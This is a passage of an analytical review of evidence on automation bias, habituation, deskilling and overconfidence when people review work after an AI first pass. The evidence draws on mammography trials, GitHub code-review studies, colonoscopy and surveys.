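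Experience seems to help more in some tasks than in others. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans, some of which an AI had wrongly marked. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable 63% of the time without the AI's marks but only 23% of the time with them. Very experienced readers did so 63% of the time either way. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, and the experiment didn't test what happens when the AI misses something.

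### When the AI misses the cancer

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, did test this. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read the same ones with a commercial AI that marked suspicious areas. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed. The median reader found 71% of these without AI but only 39% with it.

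That 39% is a residual detection rate, and the 71% is the comparison that the GPT-4 code review experiment lacked. The same people read the same scans both times, so harder cases can't explain the drop from 71% to 39%.

It is less clear that the readers put less effort into searching. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the researchers attribute the missed cancers to reduced search effort. But eye tracking showed 0.44 fixations per second on those cancers with AI and 0.47 without, a 6% drop that seems too small to explain a fall of nearly half in detection. Readers may also have looked at the cancers without recognising them, as the students who inspected circuit boards after a robot seem to have done.

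Another possibility is that the AI made readers less willing to call anything suspicious. With AI, they correctly cleared 39% of the healthy women whose scans it had wrongly marked, up from 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram on which the AI had marked three areas, with suspicion scores of 10% and 35%. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm without AI, but only two did with it. The low scores may have reassured them despite the marks. If readers became more reluctant to recall women in general, they would have raised fewer false alarms and missed more cancers without searching any less.

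The study was small, used one company's software and included far more AI errors than a screening clinic would see. The readers had little experience working with AI, but their long experience reading mammograms didn't prevent the drop. Similarly, training made Skitka's students less likely to follow an aid's bad advice but no better at noticing what it hadn't flagged.

Focusing on the areas AI marks helps when the cancers are there, even if radiologists look at less of the scan. In another eye-tracking study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, 12 radiologists were more accurate with AI, and they looked more at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast. They took about as long per scan, 30.8 seconds with AI and 29.4 without, according to *Sharper screening AI boosts radiologist accuracy and focus*.

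### Do doctors trust a colleague more than an AI?

A first opinion from another doctor could also mislead a reader. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) directly compared AI and human first readers. Four radiologists each read the mammograms of 220 women after a first reader had marked them. The first reader was an AI for a random half of the cases and one of five other radiologists for the rest. Marks from the AI and the radiologists looked the same, and the second readers learned who had made them in only half of the cases.

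When the first reader was wrong, the second reader's odds of reaching the right decision were about twice as high if the first reader was the AI. Telling second readers who had made the marks raised the share of errors they corrected from 13.6% to 19.1%. Perhaps radiologists trust an AI less than a colleague, but the AI's mistakes may also have been easier to spot. Second readers rejected 63% of the AI's false alarms about large harmless calcium deposits but only 21% of those about harmless masses.

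Most of the errors the second readers corrected were false alarms. The first reader missed a cancer in 52 readings, and the second reader found it in 20 of them (38%). Sossavi and colleagues don't report this rate separately for AI and human first readers. Second readers dismissed a correctly marked cancer in 13 readings, all when the first reader was the AI. Final decisions were less accurate after the AI (80.8%) than after a colleague (85.0%), mainly because the AI raised more false alarms. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the AI.

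Sánchez describes an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels. So a colleague's wrong opinion can mislead doctors too, though they may be more sceptical of an AI in some settings.

### The Swedish screening trial

The best evidence on whether the review as a whole gets worse comes from a randomised trial of almost 106,000 women in the Swedish breast screening programme, which Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. In the other group, an AI first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists then read those that scored 10, and one read the rest.

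The radiologists always saw the score. For scores of 8 to 10, the AI also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists first looked at the scan without the marks. The researchers expected the scores to influence the radiologists and wanted to "take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They hoped low scores would lead to fewer false alarms and high scores to fewer dismissed cancers.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The detection rates in the table come from an earlier analysis that Sánchez summarises, and the number of readings comes from the interim analysis of the first 80,000 women.

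| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists (interim) | 46,345 | 83,231 |

Screening with AI found more cancers with 44% fewer readings and no more false alarms. The trial also met its goal of showing that AI would not increase the number of cancers diagnosed between screenings by more than 20%. The difference in that number could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.41).

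The rise in sensitivity doesn't mean that far fewer missed cancers surfaced later. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the cancers diagnosed afterwards:

6.4/(6.4 + 1.55) ≈ 80.5%.

Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 were diagnosed between screenings. So most of the extra cancers probably wouldn't have been diagnosed before the next screening. Finding them early may still save lives, but some might never have done any harm. The trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer.

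Lång and colleagues argue that the AI did not seem to bias readers harmfully, because false alarms hadn't increased. This is weak evidence, since a radiologist who is less careful after seeing a low score would miss cancers rather than raise false alarms. The later figures on cancers diagnosed between screenings are a better test, but they compare one whole screening process with another, so they don't show how many cancers radiologists would have found in the low-scoring scans without seeing the scores. The trial also can't rule out effects that take years to appear, such as the loss of skill reported among endoscopists.

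### How can readers miss more while screening finds more?

Carelessness with low-risk scans might do very little harm, because few of the cancers found were in scans with low scores. In the interim results, about three-quarters of the women in the AI group had scores of 1 to 7, and radiologists found only six cancers among them. They found 30 among women with scores of 8 or 9, and 208 among the 7% of women who scored 10. If radiologists had ignored every scan scoring 7 or below, they would have missed six of the 244 cancers they found. They may also have missed other cancers among the low-scoring scans.

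The results of Taib and colleagues could be compatible with those of the Swedish trial. Suppose an AI marks 80 of 100 cancers. With AI, readers find fewer of the 20 unmarked cancers (39% instead of 71%, as in the eye-tracking experiment) but more of the 80 marked ones.

| | Cancers | Found without AI | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by the AI | 80 | 60 | 73 |
| Not marked | 20 | 14 | 8 |
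| Total | 100 | 74 | 81 |

Six women are worse off because the lack of an AI mark misled the reader, but 13 others benefit from the AI's marks. The totals are close to the sensitivities in the Swedish trial, although the trial also changed the number of readers. An experiment on only the unmarked cancers would find a serious loss, even though a trial would find a clear gain in the total.

The gain depends on the AI marking cancers that people overlook, and *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* suggests there are many of these. In a retrospective review, experts rated 26% of the cancers that humans had missed as very visible, compared with 17% of those that the AI had missed. Readers should find it easy to accept an AI mark on a very visible cancer.

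Other trials suggest that AI can improve screening overall. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a Swedish study in which one radiologist plus AI found at least as many cancers as two radiologists, and a Korean study in which readers working alone found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women when they used AI and 5.01 when they didn't. The Korean study is closer to ordinary code review, where one colleague often reads a change after the AI.

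But the gain isn't guaranteed. Clinics across the United States adopted an earlier generation of software that marked mammograms. Pesapane writes in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that studies of hundreds of thousands of women later failed to find the expected benefit. Removing the human reader can also cause more missed cancers than it prevents. In one calculation in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, an AI that cleared about 85,000 scans without human review would miss 223 cancers. Radiologists had missed 82 of those too, so the AI would add 141 misses. It would also send radiologists 66 cancers they had originally missed. Even if they found half of those on a second chance, the system would miss 108 more cancers than before.

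### Too much weight or too little?

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that radiologists reading chest X-rays trusted AI too little, whereas the experiments so far might suggest that they trust it too much. The AI's predictions were more accurate than those of 78% of the 227 radiologists in the study, but seeing them didn't improve the radiologists' accuracy on average. Accuracy improved when the AI was confident and fell when it was uncertain. Giving radiologists the patient's clinical history, which the AI didn't have, improved their accuracy.

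Agarwal and colleagues explain this with two errors. Radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own judgement, and they treated its prediction as independent evidence even though both came partly from the same X-ray. In a simplified form of their model,

log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(own odds).

An ideal reader has *b* = *d* = 1 and counts only the information from the AI that she doesn't already have. A reader whose *b* is smaller than her *d* gives the AI too little weight.

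Suppose that 10% of patients have a condition, and a faint shadow on a scan makes a radiologist 40% sure that a patient has it. Her odds have risen sixfold, from 1:9 to 2:3. An AI also gives 40%, based on the same shadow. If the AI's prediction reflects nothing else, she should stay at 40%. If she treats it as fresh evidence, her odds rise sixfold again and she becomes 80% sure. Even if she underweights the prediction, giving it only half weight (*b* = 0.5), she becomes too confident, at about 62%, and may order an unnecessary follow-up.

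In the model, the AI's help can be harmful if a reader counts the same evidence twice, but not if the reader only gives the AI's assessment too little weight, because moving too little in the right direction is still an improvement.

This is consistent with Dratsch and colleagues' results. A radiologist who always moves halfway towards a more accurate AI's answer isn't using the AI enough, but may still move far enough to be wrong when the AI is wrong. Radiologists also rejected about a fifth of the correct BI-RADS suggestions they saw. But in the chest X-ray experiment, "correct" meant agreeing with the average opinion of five experts, because most of the conditions have no definitive test. A radiologist who noticed something that all five experts had missed would be counted as wrong.

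### Does this apply to code and documents?

Some of the evidence from radiology probably applies to people who review code or documents. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes that screening radiologists read hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer. Programmers who review many sound changes also have long stretches with no serious fault to find, and in both jobs a second reader can catch what the first one missed. People who review code or documents can also count the same evidence twice.

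But a screening radiologist is looking for one disease and can check a mark within seconds. A code reviewer has to look for bugs, poor design and missing features, and an AI that is good at finding bugs may be poor at finding the other two. Reviewing a paper or a strategy may be more like diagnosing a complicated patient from written notes. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of that task, in which 50 doctors scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors didn't have to start from GPT-4's answer, so this wasn't quite an AI first pass, but most of GPT-4's advantage didn't carry over to them.

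The Swedish radiologists were also unusually well practised, with 12 of the 16 reading at least 5,000 mammograms a year. Few programmers or referees get that much practice at finding one kind of fault. Screening programmes can also notice if an AI starts to make things worse by counting the cancers diagnosed between screenings. A software team may never learn which of its approved changes contained a serious fault.

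The lack of an AI warning may also be much weaker evidence of safety in code review. In the Swedish trial, radiologists found about one cancer in every 5,000 scans that the AI scored from 1 to 7, so a low score was good evidence that a scan was clear. If one code change in ten has a serious bug and the AI finds a third of these bugs, about as many as the best agents found in *CR-Bench-v2*, then about 7% of the changes it leaves unmarked still have a serious bug, even if it never raises a false alarm. A programmer who relaxes as much with unmarked changes as a radiologist does with low-risk scans will let many more bugs through.

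## Does scrutiny fade, or skill decline, with long use?

Over years of using an AI reviewer, a team's human reviewers could pay less and less attention when the AI is there, and they could get worse at finding faults without it. Either change would make them miss more. But a programmer whose attention has slipped can still find a bug if told the file contains one, while a programmer who has lost the skill, or never learned it, may not.

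A loss of skill matters even if reviewers always have the AI, because when it misses a fault, the reviewer has to find it without help.

### Do reviewers become more lenient?

The most detailed records of fading attention concern code that AI agents wrote, not code that an AI reviewed. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews that 400 GitHub users wrote over seven months in 2025. Each user had reviewed at least ten pull requests by agents. Habituation is a decline in attention from repeatedly seeing the same kind of item.

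Approval rates rose from 30.1% in the first half of people's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. About half of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving and the rest didn't change. The rise was larger between the first and last tenths of people's reviews.

| | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
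| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words in those comments, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload explains this best, because the reviewers commented less as well as approving more often. They argue that reviewers who had simply learned that the agents were good would also approve more often, but would keep inspecting the code as closely.

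However, the number of comments depends both on how many problems there are to find and on how closely someone looks. Suppose approvals never come with comments on specific lines, and all other reviews average 1.4 such comments. If reviewers approve 27.9% of the time, the average is 0.721 × 1.4 ≈ 1.01 comments per review. If they approve 42.4% of the time, it is 0.576 × 1.4 ≈ 0.81, which is almost as low as the 0.79 in the table. Some approvals do come with comments, so the rise in approvals probably accounts for less of the drop in comments than this calculation suggests. But the drop may still add little to what the approval rates already show.

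A simpler explanation for the extra approvals is that the agents' code got better. The agents received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their study did not measure code quality. They found that pull requests had not become shorter, but a change of the same length can contain fewer bugs.

They also found that approvals tracked a reviewer's experience more closely than the date, which seems to count against the explanation that the agents got better. But reviewers gain experience as time passes, so the two are hard to separate, especially when the typical reviewer wrote only 17 reviews. The code could also improve with the reviewer's experience, because the reviewer is sometimes the person who gave the agent its task and may have learned which tasks it handles well.

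The comparison with human-written code is more useful. In January, reviewers' approval rate was 30.7% for agents' pull requests and 37.8% for people's in the same projects. By June, the rate was about 10 percentage points higher for agents' than for people's. Greater leniency toward all code would not explain this reversal by itself, but better code from the agents could.

The reviews also arrived later, with the median time from the opening of a pull request to its review rising from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Yu and colleagues suggest that pull requests waited longer in the queue and that reviewers spent less time actively inspecting them. The records don't include when reviewers started reading, so they can't establish how long each inspection took.

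A follow-up in September, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), tested whether the comments had also become less substantive. It measured how varied the words in 10,104 comments were, how often they referred to specific code, and whether they asked a question or suggested a change. None of the four measures clearly declined with experience. The average comment had 17.6 words in the first tenth of reviews and 17.5 in the last, so the drop in words per review came almost entirely from people writing fewer comments.

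This counts mildly against habituation, because a reviewer who had stopped paying close attention would probably write vaguer comments. But the wording of a comment can't show which faults the reviewer missed. The follow-up did find that each reviewer's later comments differed from their earlier ones by more than chance would explain, possibly because they were reviewing different code. The follow-up used the same reviews as the original paper, so it doesn't independently confirm that approvals rose. It also found no clear trend in approvals of human-written code, whereas the original reported a fall. The follow-up's reading seems safer, since the lowest monthly figure came from only 207 reviews.

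Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, used the same public dataset to follow 669 developers before and after agents arrived in their projects, and compared them with 228 developers in projects without agents. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive in both groups. Awan concludes that wider changes in software development explain this better than agents do. Developers in the comparison group may have used other AI tools, including AI reviewers, so the result doesn't rule out an effect from AI in general. But without a comparison group, it would be easy to mistake a trend that was happening anyway for an effect of agents.

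### Why did reviews get stricter at firms with agents?

Evidence from companies suggests the opposite. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records from 718 firms that subscribe to a service for analysing their engineers' work. It compares firms that adopted AI coding agents with firms that adopted them later or not at all. After adoption, developers submitted 23% more pull requests, but review became the bottleneck and the firms did not finish significantly more software.

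Pull requests took 49% longer to go from submission to merge, according to Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026). Reviewers requested changes on nearly twice the share of pull requests and left 35% more comments per pull request. Reviewers approving code without reading it would not produce these figures.

The 49% includes time spent waiting for a reviewer, so it doesn't show that anyone read more carefully. A November update with data from 655 firms, described in Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026), separates waiting from active review. Changes waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and active review took 58.5% longer. That active time may still include periods when the author was revising the code and nobody was reading it. Woodruff had written two days earlier that most teams were turning review into a rubber stamp,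 and he took the update as evidence that he was wrong.

The extra comments are less convincing evidence, because AI reviewers wrote some of them. By March 2026, AI accounted for 23.3% of all review comments at the firms. Suppose a group of pull requests would have received 100 comments before adoption, all from people. A 35% increase brings the total to 135. If AI wrote 23.3% of those, people wrote about 104, hardly more than before. The rise in requested changes is better evidence that people objected more, unless AI reviewers made many of those requests too.

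The code probably gave reviewers more to object to. In Chen and Stratton's model, AI can both increase the amount of code that reaches reviewers and lower its quality. Yet Woodruff reports that the update found no significant change in bug reports per developer, which suggests that reviewers caught many of the extra faults. He adds that firms that pay to analyse their engineering may be more disciplined than most, and that bug reports are a poor guide to serious outages.

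These results don't necessarily contradict the rise in approvals on GitHub. Chen and Stratton compared reviews before and after a firm adopted agents, while Yu and colleagues compared the same person's earlier and later reviews of agents' code. Reviewers could become stricter when agents first send them a lot of dubious code, then relax as they get used to reviewing it. The GitHub reviewers did approve agents' code less often than people's at first. If they later relaxed because the code had improved, they may never have scrutinized it less than it needed.

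### Would the same happen with AI reviews?

A reviewer can judge a coding agent by the code it wrote, but she has to judge an AI reviewer partly by the problems it missed, which she usually discovers only by checking the code herself.

Fading attention could be hard to notice because a reviewer who reads less carefully also catches fewer of the AI's mistakes. Suppose an AI reviewer misses a serious fault in one change out of 20, and a careful human reading catches half of those faults. A programmer who reads every change carefully will catch one of these misses about once every 40 changes. If she starts reading only one change in four carefully and skims the rest without finding anything, she will catch one about once every 160 changes. The AI will seem four times as reliable, although only her reading has changed, and she may decide that she can read even less.

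Hearing about later failures could correct her impression, but a bug may surface months after the review, and the person who fixes it may not tell the people who approved the code.

The hospital records that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues analysed are closer to an AI first pass and cover a longer period. Radiologists there rejected the AI's findings less often over time, but this decline concerns only clots that the AI reported, so it can't show whether radiologists became worse at finding the ones it missed.

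### Can people still do the work without the AI?

The best-known evidence of declining skill comes from colonoscopy, where AI can point out growths on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel. The usual measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer). Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied how doctors who regularly used AI performed without it in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025).

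Researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI. According to Sánchez, the 19 doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. If the earlier rate had continued, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients. All the doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, the researchers told The Hospitalist, so inexperience doesn't explain the drop.

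After introducing the AI, the centres randomly chose which examinations would use it, as Reiss notes in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*. This makes it unlikely that doctors were saving the AI for the patients most likely to have adenomas. But the comparison between the earlier and later periods was not randomised, and Sánchez points out that the season, the mix of patients or some other trend could have changed between them. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is also wide, from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

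The researchers were surprised that the drop was larger at centres with higher starting rates. Some of that pattern could be chance, because a centre that happens to have an unusually good three months will tend to do worse in the next three, whether or not it has started using AI.

Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill that doctors have built up over thousands of examinations. They may instead have got used to waiting for the machine to point things out, and kept waiting when it was off. If so, they could break the habit fairly quickly, whereas they would have to relearn a lost skill. The study can't show which explanation is right, because it doesn't follow the doctors through a long period without AI.

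There is little evidence on whether doctors gain or lose skill when they use AI in colonoscopy, according to *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, which introduces a prospective Norwegian trial of the question. The paper also notes that earlier randomised trials suggested the AI helps doctors find more growths, but recent studies of ordinary practice have questioned this.

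*Impact of AI assistance on student agency* (Darvishi et al., 2024) reports a randomised experiment on a task closer to written review. In ten courses, 1,625 students gave feedback on one another's work. For four weeks, an AI prompted them to improve feedback that was too general or lacked suggestions. The researchers then randomly divided the students into four groups for another four weeks. One group kept the AI prompts, one lost them, one received a checklist for monitoring their own feedback instead, and one had both.

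Students tended to rely on the AI's prompts without learning to do the same thing for themselves. When the prompts were removed, a self-check list made up some of the difference but was less effective than the AI. Students who had both did no better than those who had only the AI. Adding a self-check to an AI's advice may therefore not do much, even though one helps when the AI is gone.

This doesn't show that the AI made students worse. They all had the prompts for the first four weeks, so there was no comparison group that had never used AI. They may have failed to gain a skill rather than lost one. The AI also commented on feedback that people had already written, as the tool at ICLR 2025 did. The experiment is therefore better evidence about reliance on reminders than about the ability to find faults after an AI has reviewed the work.

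A loss of skill might do little harm to the combined review while the AI is working well. The Polish doctors' detection rate fell by about a fifth. Suppose a code reviewer who would find 50% of faults alone suffers the same relative loss and now finds 39.5%. If she works after an AI that finds 60%, and the remaining faults are of average difficulty, the total falls only from 80% to about 76%. If the AI is unavailable, or the team starts a project in a language the AI handles badly, the total falls from 50% to 39.5%. The team might not notice her loss of skill until then.

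### Why can short experiments miss these effects?

Complacency can appear within 20 minutes in a flight simulator, but the changes on GitHub were much more gradual. Approval rates there rose by 14.5 percentage points between the first and last tenths of people's reviews, and a typical person wrote 17 reviews in all. At that pace, three reviews would raise the approval rate by less than three points. The number of reviews that an experiment needs at each stage to detect a change of size δ reliably is roughly

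16*p*(1 − *p*)/δ²,

where *p* is the starting approval rate. For a rise from 30% to 33%, that is about 3,700 reviews at each stage, if the reviews are independent. The GPT-4 experiment had 24 reviews in each condition, and nobody did more than three.

Participants in experiments also know they are being studied, and researchers often show them far more faults than they would see at work. Both probably keep them alert. A programmer who has read 200 sound AI reviews in a row on the job has neither reason to stay alert.

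Short experiments are even worse at detecting a loss of skill, because participants bring skills they learned over years of working without AI. If a radiologist reads 60 scans alone and reads them again with AI six weeks later, the comparison shows how the AI affects someone who can already read scans, but not how five years of reading with AI would affect her skill, or whether a trainee who had always had AI would become as skilled as she is.

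A better study would randomly give an AI reviewer to some teams and not others, then have everyone review code with seeded faults every few months without the AI. Researchers could compare the teams' unaided detection rates over time. They would also need to seed faults in the code people review during normal AI use, to show whether attention faded before skill did. Such a study would be hard to run for long because people change jobs, teams without the AI would probably want it, and the company would replace the model with a better one during the study.

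Long use could also make people better at working with an AI, and a short experiment would miss that as well. A programmer who has used the same AI reviewer for a year may know, as a new user would not, that it rarely flags design problems or missing features, and may look for those first.

### How do reviewers learn to review?

People get better at reviewing a project partly by working on it. In 248,695 review comments from an open-source community and a company, Wen (2018) found that reviewers raised more technical and project-specific issues as they gained experience with a project. Practice at reviewing may not be the whole cause, because reviewers also learn by writing code, and those who dislike technical work may leave. But it is hard to see how anyone could learn a project's particular weaknesses without reading a lot of its code closely.

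Companies depend heavily on this knowledge. In the November data that Woodruff describes, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of reviews. A company can buy more AI reviews at any time, but it can't quickly get more people who remember why the billing system rounds a number the way it does.

Newcomers have the most to lose because they are still learning to find faults. Suppose a new programmer needs to read 200 changes closely before she can spot the faults that a senior colleague would. This would take her 20 weeks at ten changes a week, but 100 weeks, or nearly two years, if she has an AI review of every change and reads only two a week closely. Meanwhile, she may look equally productive because she can pass on the AI's comments, so the team might not discover the gap in her skill until its senior reviewers leave.

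An AI reviewer also tends to remove the faults that newcomers could have practised on. A newcomer can find a missing check for an empty value before she can judge whether two services should share a database, and finding the easy fault may teach her how the code fits together. If the AI always finds the easy faults first, she is left with ones she can't yet see.

AI can also teach a newcomer by pointing out more faults than a busy colleague would, explaining each one, and answering questions she would be embarrassed to ask. But the students in Darvishi and colleagues' experiment had AI prompts for four weeks and still relied on them. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* raises a similar concern, that junior developers who rely heavily on AI to write code may struggle to understand or finish it. A newcomer would probably learn more by looking for faults herself before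 reading the AI's list, because she could then see what she had missed.

It isn't clear that people are getting less practice overall. Chen and Stratton found that the share of workers who review code rose by 14% after firms adopted coding agents, according to Slashdot, and Woodruff reports that the November update estimates a 43.4% increase in review labour. Developers at these firms are writing less code and reviewing more. That could make them better reviewers if they read the code closely, but they will learn much less if they mostly read the AI's comments.

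## Do authors and reviewers become more confident, and with reason?

An AI review can affect people's confidence in the work, in their own review of it, or in the AI, and these don't have to move together. For example, a programmer might be more confident than usual that a code change is safe because the AI has checked it, while knowing that she barely read it herself.

A person's confidence is well calibrated when it matches how often they are right. Suppose a programmer approves 100 changes and says she is 95% sure that each is free of serious faults. If about 95 of them are, she is well calibrated. If only 85 are, she is overconfident, and if 99 are, she is underconfident.

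In an invented example, one change in ten starts with a serious fault, and the author fixes every fault that the AI or the reviewer finds. The right level of confidence then depends on how well both the AI and the reviewer find faults.

| | Share of remaining faults the reviewer finds | Share of merged changes that are sound |
|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer, no AI | 50% | 95% |
| Careful reviewer, AI finds 60% | 50% | 98% |
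| Inattentive reviewer, AI finds 60% | 10% | 96% |
| Inattentive reviewer, AI finds 30% | 10% | 94% |

An inattentive reviewer using the better AI should be slightly more confident in the code than a careful reviewer working alone, but far less confident in her own review. If she uses the weaker AI, she should be less confident in both.

### Is unchanged confidence a good sign?

AI made no clear difference to reviewers' stated confidence in either the code review experiment by Tufano and colleagues or the ICML experiment by Kim and colleagues. But unchanged confidence can be misplaced if the reviewer has examined less. Suppose a referee usually reads a whole paper and rates her confidence at four out of five. This time she reads only the AI's review and the two sections it criticises, and again gives a four. She has less reason for that rating, unless the AI checked the rest of the paper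 as well as she would have.

In the code experiment, developers who started from GPT-4's review caught no more of the seeded faults in their finished reviews than unaided developers did, so they had no reason to be more confident. Those who started from the complete review had good reason to be, but they couldn't tell that it was complete.

Ratings like these can't show whether anyone was well calibrated, because nobody knows how many faults a reviewer should find to justify a rating of 3.7 out of five. A study could test calibration better by asking reviewers how many serious faults they think are left and comparing their answers with the number of seeded faults they missed.

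### Do people think less when they trust the AI more?

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Each gave three examples of tasks they had used it for and said whether they had thought critically about each one. They said they had in 555 of 936 examples (59%). This mostly meant checking the quality of the AI's output, for example against other sources or their own knowledge.

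People also rated, from one to five, how confident they were that the AI could do the task, that they could do it themselves, and that they could evaluate the AI's output. The odds of reporting critical thinking were about half as high for each extra point of confidence in the AI, so a 60% chance, for example, would drop to about 43%. The odds were about 30% higher for each extra point of confidence in their own ability, and about 36% higher for each extra point of confidence in evaluating the output.

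General trust in AI made no significant difference once the analysis included these ratings. A reviewer who is sceptical about AI in general may still accept its verdict with little scrutiny if she thinks it does that kind of task well.

These results are self-reported correlations, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they don't establish causation. Confidence in the AI may make people think less critically, but an easy task could also produce both the confidence and the reduced thinking. One participant who had asked ChatGPT to make a passage sound professional said that critical thinking "didn't feel relevant", which seems reasonable. The effect may also run the other way, since people who check an AI's output closely will often find mistakes and lose confidence in it. Lee and colleagues also noticed that participants sometimes confused less effort with less critical thinking.

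Most participants were producing work with an AI, not reviewing work that an AI had already checked. If the pattern carries over to review, people who could have done the review alone are the most likely to keep thinking, while newcomers with little confidence in their own judgement are more likely to defer to the AI.

### Do people overestimate how well they did with AI?

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (2024), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. Participants had to consult ChatGPT at least once about each problem. On average they solved 13.0 problems but thought they had solved 16.5.

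Aalto University's news item about the research is titled *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, which suggests that AI causes the overestimate. The second experiment by Fernandes and colleagues casts doubt on this because it included a group without AI. The researchers also offered both groups a bonus for estimating their scores accurately.

| | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
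| People | 245 | 207 |
| Problems solved (mean) | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Problems they thought they had solved (mean) | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Overestimate | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Confidence in correct answers (out of 100) | 86 | 78 |
| Confidence in wrong answers (out of 100) | 83 | 73 |

People overestimated their scores by nearly four problems with or without AI. ChatGPT raised their scores and their estimates by about the same amount. The first experiment suggested that people were more biased with AI, but its comparison group came from an earlier study by other researchers that worded the question slightly differently.

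However, people with ChatGPT were about ten points more confident in their wrong answers, so someone who only rechecks answers that feel doubtful would probably recheck fewer of the wrong ones. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) offers a possible reason: fluent AI answers remove the signs of difficulty that normally prompt people to check.

Even without AI, people's doubts were a poor guide to their errors. They were more confident in a correct answer than in one of their own wrong answers only about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With ChatGPT, the figure was 62%.

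People who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores slightly more, with a correlation of about 0.2 in both experiments. Engineers' familiarity with AI may therefore not protect them from overconfidence.

Other tasks can give different results. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a six-point final test. On average, they underestimated their scores by between half a point and one point, with no significant difference between those who had used AI and those who hadn't. Neither this experiment nor Fernandes and colleagues' experiment with a comparison group shows that AI made people worse at judging their own scores. But both used questions with known answers, while a reviewer has to judge whether she has missed something that nobody has pointed out.

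### Do programmers think they understand what they approve?

In the LeadDev survey that Kerner reported, only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. The survey covered 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, of whom 325 completed it. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and has an interest in results that make human review look overstretched. The question was also about code that an AI had written, not code that an AI had reviewed.

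The low figure may reflect good calibration, since people who don't fully understand a change shouldn't be very confident about it. Approving the change anyway would be more worrying. In the same survey, 68% said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny, and only 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change could affect the rest of the system.

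Many teams also have no way to find out whether their confidence is justified. Only 22% of respondents said their organisations track faults that reach users after review, and 24% said their organisations track no measures of code review. Without those records, a programmer who is 95% sure of each change she approves would not find out if only 85% of them were sound.

### What do authors do with an AI's feedback?

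Google's Paper Assistant Tool gave feedback on about 4,500 papers before the ICML 2026 submission deadline, on average within about half an hour. *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, by Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, reports a survey of 869 authors, 92.1% of whom said they would use the tool again. Among authors whose papers contained experiments, 31% said the feedback had prompted them to run new ones. Among those whose papers contained theory, 35.4% said the tool had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix.

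A substantial minority of authors did serious further work and didn't treat the AI's review as approval. But Google built the tool, satisfied authors may have been more likely to respond, and there was no comparison group. Authors often run extra experiments and repair proofs in the last two weeks before a deadline, even without AI feedback.

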